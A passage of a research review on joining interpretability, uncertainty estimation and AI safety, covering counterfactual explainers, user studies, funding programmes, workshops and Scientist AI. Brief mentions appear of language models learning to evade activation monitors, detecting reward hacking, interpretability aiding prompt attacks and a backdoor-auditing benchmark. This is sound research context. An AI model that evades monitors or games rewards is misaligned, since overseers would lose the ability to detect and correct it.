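- **Discriminativeness** (it clearly belongs to the new class): low aleatoric uncertainty.
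- **Robustness** (it survives retraining on new data): low average total uncertainty in the surrounding area.
- **Feasibility** (there is a realistic path to it): low epistemic uncertainty around every step.

This scheme still needs a measure of distance to keep the change small or limit it to a few features. Uncertainty also cannot show which changes are possible for the applicant, so someone has to specify that she can't become younger.

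The researchers built two explainers that start from the original case and change it gradually. Until the desired decision reaches a probability of 50%, each step is meant to raise that probability and reduce epistemic uncertainty nearby. After that, the search also reduces aleatoric uncertainty, and it stops at a chosen probability or after a set number of steps. One explainer uses only uncertainty, while the other also penalises distance from the original case.

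They tested both on nine tabular data sets, using only the numerical features, with ensembles of 20 small neural networks. The table gives the results for FICO, a credit data set, alongside those of three existing methods. Distances are in units of each feature's typical spread, and lower is better.

| Method | Probability of desired decision | Distance from original case | Distance from nearest real case |
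|---|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | 51% | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| DICE | 75% | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| FACE | 60% | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Uncertainty only | 98% | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Uncertainty and distance | 66% | 2.6 | 0.5 |

FACE scores zero in the last column because it picks its counterfactuals from real cases. A fourth existing method, CLUE, which also uses uncertainty, found no counterfactuals on this data set or on seven of the others.

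The explainer that used only uncertainty reached a probability of at least 95% on all nine data sets, but often by moving far from any real case. This is a problem for the theory that low epistemic uncertainty keeps a counterfactual realistic. On breast cancer data, even the explainer with a distance penalty ended up 754 units from the nearest real case, compared with 0.8 for DICE. Sokol and colleagues attribute the uncertainty-only explainer's poor plausibility scores to the test's use of distance. But gaps this large suggest that the networks gave similar predictions for cases unlike anything in their training data, which made their epistemic uncertainty misleadingly low.

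Adding distance usually helped. The second explainer stayed closer to the original case than DICE on eight data sets and closer to real cases on seven. The comparison may slightly favour the second explainer, because the researchers tuned their own explainers, as well as FACE and CLUE, on the measures used for scoring, but don't report doing so for the other two methods.

They did not test the explanations on people, and they warn that information about uncertainty could overburden users without technical training. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactuals on users, comparing those that give a range of values with those that give a single value. But it did not vary the model's accuracy, so it could not determine whether users' trust was justified.

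### Deciding when and how to explain

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to choose which explanation to give. If epistemic uncertainty is high, the method withholds the explanation and reports that the model lacks training, much as Tomsett and colleagues would want for the new camouflage pattern. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, it gives a counterfactual, because a small change to the input is likely to alter the decision. If both are low, it lists the most important features.

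A borderline loan applicant would therefore learn what change would win approval, while one with huge unpaid debts would learn that the debts were the deciding factor. Someone unlike any previous applicant would learn only that the model had too little data on similar cases. The bank would still have to pass that person's case to a member of staff for a decision.

Zhu and colleagues tested the assumptions behind these rules on ten tabular data sets. They used the nearest training example with a different label as the counterfactual. The distance to this example fell as aleatoric uncertainty rose, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.89 when they estimated uncertainty from a case's nearest neighbours. This way of estimating uncertainty nearly guarantees that result, because the estimate is high when the neighbours have mixed labels, which means that an example with a different label is close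 by. With the entropy formula, the correlations were mostly weaker, and two were positive.

Feature importance scores were less stable where aleatoric uncertainty was high, as the method assumes. With the entropy formula, the correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.56. Removing the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty weakened the correlation on five of the ten data sets, although it should have made it clearer. To show why some explanations should be withheld, the researchers mainly present two odd cases, a piece of glass and a handwritten digit, whose explanations made little sense. They did not ask users whether the method helped.

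### Experiments with users

A direct test of the argument for showing both would need four groups. One would see only the prediction, and the others would also see an explanation, an uncertainty estimate or both. The researchers would have to count separately how often people follow correct and incorrect advice, because when the system is usually right, any display that makes people more compliant will seem to help. Zhang and colleagues find this pattern in an earlier study of lie detection, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. Explanations improved people's decisions but made people more likely to accept advice whether or not it was correct. For a similar reason, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continually updated review of experiments on human–AI collaboration, compares the joint result both with the human alone and with whichever of the two does better alone.

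In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help people who already have an uncertainty estimate. They showed 208 online workers eight factual claims, each with a language model's verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage and two documents that participants could open. One group also saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents. Another saw reasons for the verdict, and the third saw no explanation. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

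| Explanation, in addition to the certainty score | Used correct verdicts | Used incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| None | 73% | 36% |

People who saw reasons for the uncertainty used the fewest incorrect verdicts, but also the fewest correct ones. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, though the study could have missed a real difference of this size. Each group made about 280 decisions on incorrect verdicts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of seven percentage points, a study would need roughly 650 independent decisions per group.

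Two features of the design limit what the experiment can show. The researchers chose the claims so that high-certainty and low-certainty verdicts were wrong equally often, which meant the certainty score did not indicate which verdicts were right. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and only 47% of the low-certainty ones. The experiment therefore shows that a misleading score can influence people, but not how much a well-calibrated one would help. Access to the documents may also have made the explanations less important. Participants named the documents as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else, and those without an explanation were more likely to open all of them (83%, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups).

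Medical studies have also found that uncertainty estimates can fail to prevent overreliance. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells using a model that displayed its uncertainty. When the model was wrong, they agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. The uncertainty score was low in half of the cases the model got wrong, so it gave no warning. The experts then saw explanations of the uncertainty. The study can't show that these helped, because it measured changes in the experts' confidence and had only five participants and no comparison group.

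In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian and Asan (2025) gave 28 healthcare professionals an AI system for diagnosing breast cancer. High confidence scores increased their trust so much that they relied on the system too heavily and became less accurate. Low scores made them more cautious and slower.

Some results are more encouraging. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several interfaces by how much more often people followed correct suggestions than incorrect ones. This gap widened when people could see the AI's confidence, but stayed about the same with written explanations. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) examined confidence and explanations together in a question-answering task. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. This supports one kind of explanation, but it does not show that combining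 an explanation with a confidence score works better than using either alone.

Explanations without an uncertainty estimate can make people more likely to follow an AI's advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 320 people made predictions with AI help. Those who received neutral explanations followed the advice more often than those who saw only the AI's prediction, but the explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. By contrast, a study summarised in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that vaguely hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy.

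A bank could run the four-group experiment itself, using past loans whose outcomes it knows. It should include cases where the loan officers have information the model lacks, because calibrated trust is most likely to improve decisions there.

### Uncertainty that a number cannot express

*Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) argues that a percentage is the wrong way to express some of the uncertainty that professionals face. It describes a patient who visits her doctor often with vague, changing complaints that might indicate domestic abuse. An AI system could give a probability for each possible illness, but the doctor must also decide whether to ask about the patient's home life and what to write in her record, when disclosure could put her in danger.

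Delacroix and colleagues use the term "hermeneutic uncertainty" for medical uncertainty that more data would not resolve, because reasonable people can interpret the same situation differently and professional standards change. They worry that doctors who rely on percentages will become worse at noticing what the numbers leave out. They accept that other medical uncertainty can be quantified, for example as a 70% chance that an infection is bacterial.

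They propose that professional communities decide together how a system should express such concerns. Doctors, ethicists and patient advocates might agree on when the system should raise the possibility of abuse and in what words. The system could, for example, suggest giving the patient more time to talk. They have not tested whether this leads to better decisions.

A doctor could use an estimated probability of abuse and still make the ethical judgment about what to do herself. The threshold rule for when a chatbot should answer works similarly, in that the model supplies a probability and people decide how bad each kind of error would be. This argument only partly defends numerical estimates, since people may disagree about what counts as abuse, and asking about it well involves more than a yes-or-no choice.

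The people who design the message need to know how often it appears for the right patients, even if doctors never see a percentage. If the system suggested a longer conversation at every third appointment, doctors would soon ignore it, and if it almost never suggested one, it would miss patients in danger.

Prediction sets are another way to express uncertainty without giving a percentage for each answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) suggests that, compared with a single answer and a confidence score, a set may better convey that several answers remain possible. It also points out that there is no clearly defined best way to act on a set. A set containing anaemia and depression might usefully remind the doctor to keep looking, but it could include abuse only if the system's designers had made it a possible answer.

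## Joint programmes, workshops and funding calls

Since 2016, governments and research institutes have set up several programmes that cover at least two of the three fields. A US-UK military alliance and an industrial project in France and Canada produced working software, though most of it serves one field at a time. Other attempts led to a plan, a report or a day of talks.

### The DAIS alliance

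Tomsett and colleagues' argument for giving analysts both explanations and uncertainty estimates came from the Distributed Analytics and Information Sciences International Technology Alliance (DAIS ITA). The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory sponsored the programme, and IBM led the participating universities and companies. Cardiff University's *International alliance on distributed analytics via artificial intelligence and machine learning* gives the funding as up to $80 million over ten years. The programme ran for only five years, from 2016 to 2021, so it probably cost much less. About 70 researchers and 36 doctoral students worked on it, and by its own count it produced 494 external publications.

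Trust in AI was a small part of this work. The final report (DAIS ITA, 2021) describes about 65 key achievements, mostly in military networks, data sharing between allies and the study of social influence. Only four are under the heading "Trusted AI". One is the proposal by Tomsett and colleagues, which remained a set of design requirements. Another is a set of tests that exposed problems with the metrics researchers use to judge heat maps.

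The programme's main tool for uncertainty was evidential deep learning. An ensemble needs several networks to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, but this method trains a single network to output a number representing the evidence for each answer, where 1 means no evidence. These numbers, α₁ to α_K, define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. The predicted probability of an answer is its α divided by the sum of all the αs. The table shows three invented outputs from a classifier that tells tanks from trucks.

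| α for "tank", "truck" | Probability of "tank" | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.50 | No evidence for either |
| 50, 50 | 0.50 | Plenty of evidence, evenly divided |
| 95, 5 | 0.95 | Plenty of evidence, mostly for a tank |

The first two outputs give the same probability, but the uncertainty is epistemic in the first and aleatoric in the second. DAIS researchers found that such networks could detect unfamiliar inputs, and that accuracy rose when the system left its most uncertain cases to someone else. They tested the first versions only on simulated and academic data. Tomsett and colleagues add that it is hard even to define what makes an estimate of epistemic uncertainty correct.

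The alliance came closest to a joint tool when its researchers added uncertainty to logical rules that people can read. They modified a reasoning system to handle second-order probabilities, which are probabilities with their own margins of error. For example, a rule might class a convoy as hostile if it includes a tank and is heading for the border. If the probability is 0.80 to 0.95 for the first condition and 0.90 to 1.00 for the second, and the two are independent, a simplified calculation gives 0.72 to 0.95 for the conclusion. An analyst can read the reason for the conclusion and judge how firm the conclusion is.

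This works because the model uses the rules to produce its output. Explanations of neural networks have to be inferred, and the alliance had made less progress on them. Four years into the programme, Tomsett and colleagues knew of only one study of uncertainty in explanations, which calculated the variance of SHAP scores.

### DEEL's separate libraries

DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning) aims to make machine learning reliable enough to certify for critical systems such as aircraft. It began in Toulouse in September 2018 and in Québec in May 2019. The first phase had a budget of €30 million and 27 partners, 15 of them from industry, according to *DEEL, le programme en intelligence artificielle robuste et explicable* by IRT Saint Exupéry, the Toulouse institute that helps to run DEEL. Université Laval's *L'intelligence artificielle au cœur des aéronefs* (2020) puts Québec's share at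 $7.5 million of $40 million, presumably in Canadian dollars.

By the end of 2023, the project had produced more than 80 publications and eight software libraries. IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEEL project* describes five of the libraries:

- **Xplique** explains the decisions of neural networks.
- **Puncc** applies conformal prediction.
- **Oodeel** detects images unlike those a classifier was trained on.
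- **Influenciae** finds the training examples that most influenced a model, which can reveal faulty data.
- **Deel-Lip** builds networks whose output can change only so fast as the input changes.

The last of these can guarantee that small disturbances will not alter a decision. Suppose each of a network's scores can change by no more than the image does, and "runway" scores 0.6 higher than the next answer. The two scores must together move by at least 0.6 to reverse the decision, so the image must change by at least 0.3.

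DEEL also released a dataset of runways seen from landing aircraft, with over 17,000 synthetic images and 1,800 real ones. An engineer could train a runway detector on it, then use Puncc to give the runway's position with a margin of error, Xplique to produce a heat map of the parts of the image that mattered, and Oodeel to flag unfamiliar images. But none of the library descriptions mentions an error estimate for an explanation, so the engineer would not know how far to trust the heat map.

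This division is less surprising given that the project set out to join AI with software engineering. François Laviolette, who was to lead the work at Université Laval, wanted specialists in the two fields to find out together whether methods for certifying ordinary software could work for machine learning. The project put researchers and engineers from industry in the same building, and they made more than 100 deliveries to industrial partners. Its four-year second phase began in January 2024. This phase extends the work to text and to combinations of text and images, but explainability and uncertainty quantification are still listed as separate lines of research.

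### A German centre that seems not to exist

Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, set up the ADA Lovelace Center with two Bavarian universities so that companies could work with AI researchers on specific projects. The centre marked its sixth anniversary in December 2024 with *Unser Jubiläum* (2024). Fraunhofer IIS's *»ADA Lovelace Center for Analytics, Data and Applications« combines AI research* lists explainable AI as one of the centre's nine research fields. Seuss brought researchers on explanation and uncertainty together at the centre.

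In his 2021 call for joint research, Seuss proposed two combined methods, neither of which he tested. The first would use Monte Carlo dropout to estimate uncertainty and draw it as ellipses on a heat map. The second would combine a Bayesian neural network with a model whose internal variables people can interpret, so that the system could explain its decision and its uncertainty in words.

A larger German plan came from SafeTRANS, a group that coordinates research on transport safety. Companies including Bosch, Siemens and Volkswagen joined leading academics in proposing a national research centre on safety and explainability. They sent the plan to the federal research ministry in December 2021 and published a slightly modified version in 2023 as SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications*.

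The plan covers all three fields, and parts of it would have required them to work together. Its contributors wanted uncertainty estimates good enough to use in the safety case before release and, during operation, to signal when a machine should stop or hand over to a person. They also wanted these estimates to err towards overstating danger. If the true chance of a pedestrian in the road is 10%, an estimate of 20% may cause unnecessary braking, but an estimate of 5% could lead to a death. They also asked how to measure whether an explanation reflects the model's behaviour, and whether explanations could provide guarantees about that behaviour.

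The centre does not appear to have been built. The 2023 version still describes it as a plan, and SafeTRANS's news page, *Aktuelle Meldungen*, features the roadmap but no centre, though the page may be out of date. Saarland Informatics Campus' *CERTAIN* (2023) reports that Philipp Slusallek, who contributed to the roadmap, launched a centre for trusted AI at Saarland University. This is probably a different project, because it launched in September 2023, more than two months before SafeTRANS published its roadmap.

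Smaller projects have since received money for parts of the same agenda. The research ministry is paying €1.39 million for a three-year project on explainability to make AI safe to use in fields such as healthcare and transport, according to Fraunhofer HHI's *More explainability for AI* (2024). THI's *More safety for automated driving* reports that the German Research Foundation is providing €6.1 million for work on uncertainty in automated driving, which began in January 2026. Adra's *SAFEXPLAIN* describes an EU project that combines explainable deep learning with safety engineering for cars, trains and spacecraft. One of the project's aims is to explain whether a prediction can be trusted, which is close to uncertainty quantification.

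### The US safe-AI programme

The US National Science Foundation launched the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with two charitable funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and issued calls for proposals in 2023 and 2024. The programme funds research on the safety of autonomous systems that learn, such as robots and self-driving cars. Most of the researchers it selected came from control theory, related engineering fields or formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification.

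They met at the University of Pennsylvania on 26 February 2025 with invited specialists in learning theory and language models. Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) summarise the discussions in *Science of Safe AI* and name four communities whose ideas AI safety needs: human–AI interaction, learning theory, foundation models and formal methods. Interpretability and uncertainty quantification are not among the four, but the paper's research questions include how to quantify the uncertainty of predictions and how interpretability could help defend language models against attack.

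Interpretability could also help attackers. Someone who knows which circuit responds to harmful requests can design a prompt to activate or interfere with it. Participants also noted that interpretability studies were sometimes limited to toy examples. On uncertainty, they warned that probabilistic guarantees often fail under distribution shift and are hard to combine with the stricter guarantees available for ordinary software.

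In discussing what "safety" means, some participants argued that a model should count as unsafe if it gives the right answer for the wrong reasons. For example, a program might diagnose pneumonia correctly because it recognises the hospital's label on the X-ray. To find such a fault, a researcher needs an explanation of the diagnosis and an estimate of how reliable that explanation is, so work on this kind of safety needs all three fields. Alur and colleagues mention the need for explanations, but not for error estimates on them. Their report is an agenda, not a review of results, so projects funded by individual grants may have gone further.

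### Three workshops in 2026

Workshops cost far less than research programmes, and their topic lists can show which subjects organisers think belong together. The table compares the lists from three workshops held at machine-learning conferences in 2026.

| Workshop | Uncertainty | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI (ICLR, April) | Part of a group on evaluation and deployment | Its own group, also mentioned under evaluation |
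| Epistemic Intelligence (ICML, July) | Main theme | Not listed |
| Safe AI (UAI, August) | Grouped with robustness and control | Grouped with auditing and evaluation |

The Epistemic Intelligence workshop (EIML), first held at the EurIPS conference in 2025, makes the strongest connection between uncertainty and safety. Its organisers invite papers on "AI Safety as an Epistemic Problem". These could cover systems that fail because they are overconfident about unfamiliar situations, rules for when a system should refuse to act, and alignment when the system is uncertain about what people want. Papers on reading uncertainty from a model's activations would fit these themes, but the organisers do not ask for them.

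UAI's *2nd Workshop on Safe AI* (2026) describes uncertainty, robustness and interpretability as central to the safety of AI agents, but it puts uncertainty and interpretability in separate topic groups and makes them separate subjects for the panel discussion. The workshop has no proceedings and also welcomes papers already accepted at other conferences, so it serves partly to circulate existing work.

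ICLR's 2026 workshop *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* lists 144 accepted papers. Judging by title, about 18 are on uncertainty or calibration and about 30 on interpretability. Three clearly cover both, compared with the roughly four (18 × 30 / 144) expected if the two topics were unrelated. One of the three predicts a language model's accuracy from probes of its activations, another adds randomness to models that reason through named concepts, and the third uses typical examples to decide when a model should answer.

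The difference between three and four is too small to suggest that researchers avoided the combination. The count does suggest that the workshop's stated aim of unifying the areas had little effect on what people submitted. However, a title may not show that a paper combines the areas, and reclassifying a few papers would change the result.

Other papers link safety to either interpretability or uncertainty quantification. One calculates calibrated lower bounds on how many outputs a language model will produce before an unsafe one. Another uses internal activations to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it. A third reports that language models can learn to evade activation monitors they have never encountered. A developer relying on such a monitor would need to know how much this raises its error rate. That question involves all three fields,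 but no title in the list clearly combines them.

### The Royal Statistical Society's recommendation

The Royal Statistical Society, the UK's professional body for statisticians, makes the most direct request for joint funding. The last of the nine recommendations in its *AI is Statistics*, published on 2 March 2026, is that funders support research connecting statistics, mathematics and interpretability to improve the monitoring, governance and safety of models. The society argues that a model's internal representations are statistical objects, so statisticians should help to analyse them and to build tools that detect when a model's behaviour changes.

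This agrees with the view of explanations as statistical estimates, but the society's own argument is weak. The society claims that forcing models to explain their thinking in English leads them to deceive, and its only support is a Medium blog post. Experiments on unstable circuits or poorly calibrated probes would have been better evidence.

The recommendation also names no funder, amount or deadline, so it would be hard to tell whether a later grant was a response to it. No funder is known to have responded publicly. The society is more specific about regulation. It wants a common framework that requires uncertainty estimates, robustness tests and separate results for different groups of people. As a precedent for evaluation, it cites a national programme for assessing medical treatments, which the UK set up in the 1990s because research was growing faster than the methods for judging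 it.

### Which attempts led to shared tools

The table compares the main attempts, with funding where it is known.

| Attempt | Funding | How it joined the fields | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIS | Up to $80 million | Explanations and uncertainty for the same military user | Evidential learning, readable rules with confidence bounds |
| DEEL, first phase | €30 million | All three fields, mostly as separate themes | Eight software libraries |
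| ADA Lovelace Center | – | Meetings between researchers on explanation and uncertainty | Proposals for combined methods |
| SafeTRANS | – | All three fields in one plan | A roadmap |
| US safe-AI programme | – | Safety, with questions about the other two | Research grants, a shared agenda |
| Workshops in 2026 | – | Overlapping topic lists | Talks and papers |

Both programmes that produced tools employed researchers for at least five years. Scale partly explains this, since a large programme will produce more than a one-day meeting. Workshops may also lead to collaborations that appear years later under other names.

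DAIS combined uncertainty with readable reasoning in one tool, while DEEL's libraries stayed separate. Money and time do not explain this difference, but the programmes' tasks may. DAIS researchers wanted to support one person who had to decide quickly whether to trust a conclusion, so the reason and its reliability had to appear together. DEEL supplies engineers, who can run one test after another. Two programmes are too few to establish this explanation, but a funder could test it cheaply by asking for a joint product. For instance, DEEL already has the people and software to try to put a margin of error on Xplique's explanations.

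### Scientist AI

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would need all three fields from the start. It would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories that could account for the available data. The other would answer questions by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to the more probable ones. Bengio and his colleagues want the theories to consist of statements that people can read and check.

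The system could also act as a guardrail for another AI. Before the other AI acted, Scientist AI would calculate

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data)

where the sum runs over all the theories, and block the action if the result exceeded a limit. Suppose the medical chatbot is about to tell the patient that her painkiller is safe. One theory, with a probability of 90%, puts the risk of harm at 0.1%. Another, with a probability of 10%, holds that the drugs interact badly in people with weak kidneys, and puts the risk at 20%. The average is about 2.1%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the answer. A system that used only its most probable theory would estimate the risk at 0.1% and let the answer through.

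The Scientist AI design takes its probabilities from uncertainty quantification, its readable theories from interpretability and its limit on harm from safety research. The rules with confidence bounds from DAIS are similar on a smaller scale, but people or simpler learning programs supplied those rules, whereas Scientist AI would have to find theories about almost anything.

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million from donors. He and his colleagues have derived mathematical limits on the probability of harm, assuming that the correct theory is among those the system considers. Much of the rest is still open research, which AISI's Alignment Project lists under probabilistic methods, separately from interpretability.

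The main technical doubt is whether anyone can compute the probabilities. There are far too many possible theories to list, so a neural network would have to approximate the average. Its probabilities could be as badly calibrated as those of existing language models. More computation might improve the approximation, but it would not help if every theory the system considered left out the same danger. In the example, a system that did not consider kidney disease would confidently approve the answer.

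Readable theories could also mislead. If a neural network writes the theories and then answers the question, people have to check that the answer depends on the theories. Bengio and colleagues would train the system to treat its theories as causes of the data, rather than as text that people would like to read, but experiments would have to show whether training achieves this. Researchers could change a statement in a theory and check that the probability of harm changes as it should.

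Another objection is that a system without goals may not stay that way in use. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action would most probably achieve some aim and carry out each answer, making the predictor part of an agent. The guardrail would limit this only if the operator kept it on. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer agents that act quickly, and a guardrail that blocks many harmless actions would be expensive to keep.

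## Barriers to joint work, and the case against it

No one seems to have surveyed researchers in interpretability, uncertainty quantification and AI safety about what keeps them from working together. The evidence on barriers comes from a committee on safety engineering, a panel of statisticians, a survey on a related question and several position papers. Some critics also doubt that joining the fields is worth the effort.

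### Training, careers and funding

The National Academies committee found that machine-learning researchers usually assume someone has already collected the data, while safety engineers begin by specifying which data a system needs. For a pedestrian detector, safety engineers might ask for pictures of night scenes, rain and people in wheelchairs. The committee concluded that putting learned components into physical systems safely requires a new engineering discipline that draws on both fields. This conclusion is expert judgment, and it concerns physical machines more than chatbots.

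The committee's own research agenda treats explanation and uncertainty separately. Of the ten research gaps it lists, one concerns scalable explanation methods and two concern the representation and calibration of uncertainty. None concerns the reliability of explanations.

Hiring and funding in statistics may discourage joint work. *"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI* (Donoho, Kang and colleagues, 2026) records a discussion among seven panellists at a large statistics conference in 2024 about how their field should respond to AI. One of them, Abel Rodriguez, said that academic hiring strongly favours people who develop new methods, and that applied statisticians struggle to get funding because their work doesn't fit the existing disciplines. A statistician who spent a year measuring the error rate of someone else's deception probe would probably face both problems.

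Rodriguez added that many statisticians lack basic software skills, and that they are better at studying one dataset in depth than at handling systems that run repeatedly without an expert watching. A safety monitor is such a system. Another panellist, Bhramar Mukherjee, wanted universities to employ permanent teams of data scientists with clear career paths. The record of DAIS and DEEL, which have long-term research staff, supports her proposal. But the panellists were discussing AI in general, so their remarks apply to interpretability only indirectly.

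In *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, Su (2025) warns that statisticians may start working on language models too late. Many young computer scientists have statistical training and may solve the problems themselves, and a more rigorous method that comes later may not replace one already in use. Statisticians who heed this warning still might not work more closely with interpretability researchers, because Su expects language models to remain black boxes and describes the insights from mechanistic interpretability as partial and computationally demanding. Statisticians who agreed would mostly study models' inputs and outputs.

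The only survey data are about a related problem, the barriers to research with human participants. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about these barriers and interviewed 17 of them. The table gives the average rating for some of these barriers, on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact).

| Barrier | Average rating |
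|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 |
| Effect on publication | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 |

These results apply to joint work only by analogy. One interviewee said a computational paper cost under $1,000, while another had planned a study with participants that would have cost $300,000. Estimating the error in explanations costs closer to the lower figure, so funding may matter less for joint work, but a shortage of collaborators probably matters at least as much. Technical researchers reported working across disciplines less often than sociotechnical and governance researchers did.

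The low rating for careers seems to conflict with Rodriguez's account. However, Bo and colleagues surveyed people active in the field, so they would have missed anyone who had left because the work did not help their career. Some interviewees did describe serious pressure. One doctoral student, whose adviser cared only about benchmarks, planned to include other interests in a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research.

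Nobody seems to have counted how often journals and conferences reject papers that combine the three fields. Eric Xing, also on the statisticians' panel, said that leading statistics journals emphasise mathematical work over engineering and user behaviour. That may give statisticians a reason to avoid joint projects, but it doesn't show that such papers do badly in review.

Access to the most capable models may be another barrier, because their developers usually keep the weights private. Kumaran and colleagues tested GPT-4o through its outputs but had to use a smaller, open model for their steering experiments. Su points out that many statistical questions about language models require only paid access to their outputs. Universities can afford this, but it may also steer specialists in uncertainty away from models' internals. Linjun Zhang, a statistician, attributes industry's lead to its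 money and computing power, and wants statisticians to act as auditors and calibrators. An auditor who sees only outputs can check whether a model's answers are calibrated but cannot probe its internals. Bo and colleagues did not include access to models among their barriers, so nobody knows how much it matters compared with a lack of time or collaborators.

### Cost, ground truth and standards of proof

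Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) argue for Bayesian methods in *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, but they name scalability as the main obstacle. They concede that if uncertainty estimates take much more computation than ordinary predictions, developers might do better to use that computation for a more accurate model. They also leave open whether any scalable Bayesian method can beat an ensemble. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method, often beats ensembles, but it takes far more computation. At the time, few researchers had tried Bayesian methods on language models.

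Methods that need less compute treat only a small part of the network as uncertain. One example, which did well in *RewardUQ*, is a Bayesian linear model on top of a frozen language model. Such methods ignore uncertainty about the frozen part. If the frozen model represents two different drugs identically, the uncertainty estimate from the layer on top cannot reflect the risk of confusing them.

The extra computation is a weaker objection to error estimates for explanations, because rerunning circuit discovery on 100 resampled datasets, as Méloux and colleagues recommend, does not require retraining the model.

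A harder problem is the lack of known correct explanations to test methods against. Researchers can check the calibration of a medical chatbot by comparing its answers with the correct ones, but to check the calibration of a method that explains the chatbot, they would need to know the true explanation, and several may fit equally well. They can avoid this problem by building networks that run a known program or by training models to keep a known secret. But flaws that researchers plant may be easier to find than flaws that arise by themselves, so a method's error rate on planted flaws may not hold for natural ones.

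Xihong Lin, another panellist, asked how statisticians could define a population for a model trained on text from countless websites. A confidence interval normally describes a population, such as all the voters in a country, but this text is not a sample from any clear population. The developer of the medical chatbot faces the same problem when testing it on last year's questions.

Shared benchmarks could give the three fields a common target, but the existing ones cover only parts of the problem. The National Academies committee cites HELM, a 2022 benchmark for language models, as an early example of broad testing. HELM scores accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and speed, but not explanations. The committee also reports that few public datasets exist for safety-critical applications. It wants each new dataset to divide the task into scenarios and state how much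 harm a failure could do in each.

A simple joint benchmark could use 200 small models, half of them with an implanted backdoor. Each auditing tool would output the probability that a model has a backdoor, along with the suspected trigger. Suppose the penalty is 50 points for releasing a model with a backdoor and 1 point for withholding a model without one. The best policy is then to withhold any model with more than a 1/51 (about 2%) probability of having a backdoor. The table compares three invented tools. A and B make errors equally often on both kinds of model.

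| Tool | Correct verdicts | Probabilities it gives | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0% or 100% | 255 |
| B | 95% | 5% or 95% | 100 |
| C | 50% | 50% for every model | 100 |

Tool A leads its user to release five models with backdoors and withhold five sound ones. Tool B is as accurate as A but well calibrated, so its user knows that even the models that look safe are too risky to release, and withholds all 200. Ranking the tools by accuracy alone would place A equal to B and far ahead of C, although A's user makes the worst decisions. Ranking them by calibration alone would not separate B from C, and that difference would matter if the user could run further tests on suspicious models. Checking the suspected triggers would add a score for the explanation.

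The fields also disagree about how much evidence is enough. Xing asked the panel whether someone who has safely poured a glass of water 100 times still needs the equations of fluid dynamics. In his view, rigour means getting dependable results repeatedly, with or without equations. But 100 successes show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%, which is acceptable for pouring water but far too high for a drug that could kill someone. Formal proof would give more assurance, but the National Academies committee reports that verification methods work only on small networks and cannot provide meaningful guarantees for large language models.

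The fields also require different kinds of evidence, so researchers in one could regard the others' evidence as irrelevant. An interpretability researcher might accept that a circuit produces the chatbot's dangerous advice because disabling it stops that advice on a test set. A statistician would ask how much the identified circuit changes with new data, and a safety engineer would ask how often patients will still receive dangerous advice.

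### A proposed norm for reporting uncertainty

One response is to make uncertainty reporting a condition of doing alignment research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Keivan Navaie, July 2026) proposes a code of eight principles, one of which covers uncertainty. To meet that principle fully, researchers must list their assumptions, what they know they don't know and the ways their result could fail. They must also describe the remaining risk, say what evidence would prove them wrong and, where applicable, test calibration or sensitivity.

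The record for the circuit behind the chatbot's dangerous advice might show that researchers found it with 1,000 English prompts, that 12 of its 20 connections were stable, and that nobody had tested other languages. It might also include a result that would refute the claim that disabling the circuit is enough, namely that the chatbot still gives dangerous advice in response to a reworded question with the circuit disabled.

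The requirements increase with the stakes. Exploratory work needs only a short version of this record, while a claim that a developer uses to justify releasing a model must meet all eight principles. This scaling would partly resolve the disagreement over standards of proof, because an early finding about a circuit would not have to meet a safety engineer's standard.

Navaie offers two small studies as evidence that the norm is needed. In a pilot of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication or audit of its main claim. In a separate audit, Navaie's team scored eight well-known papers from 0 to 2 on each principle, and all scored 0 for uncertainty accounting. Researchers therefore seem willing to mention limitations but rarely document them in the structured form Navaie wants.

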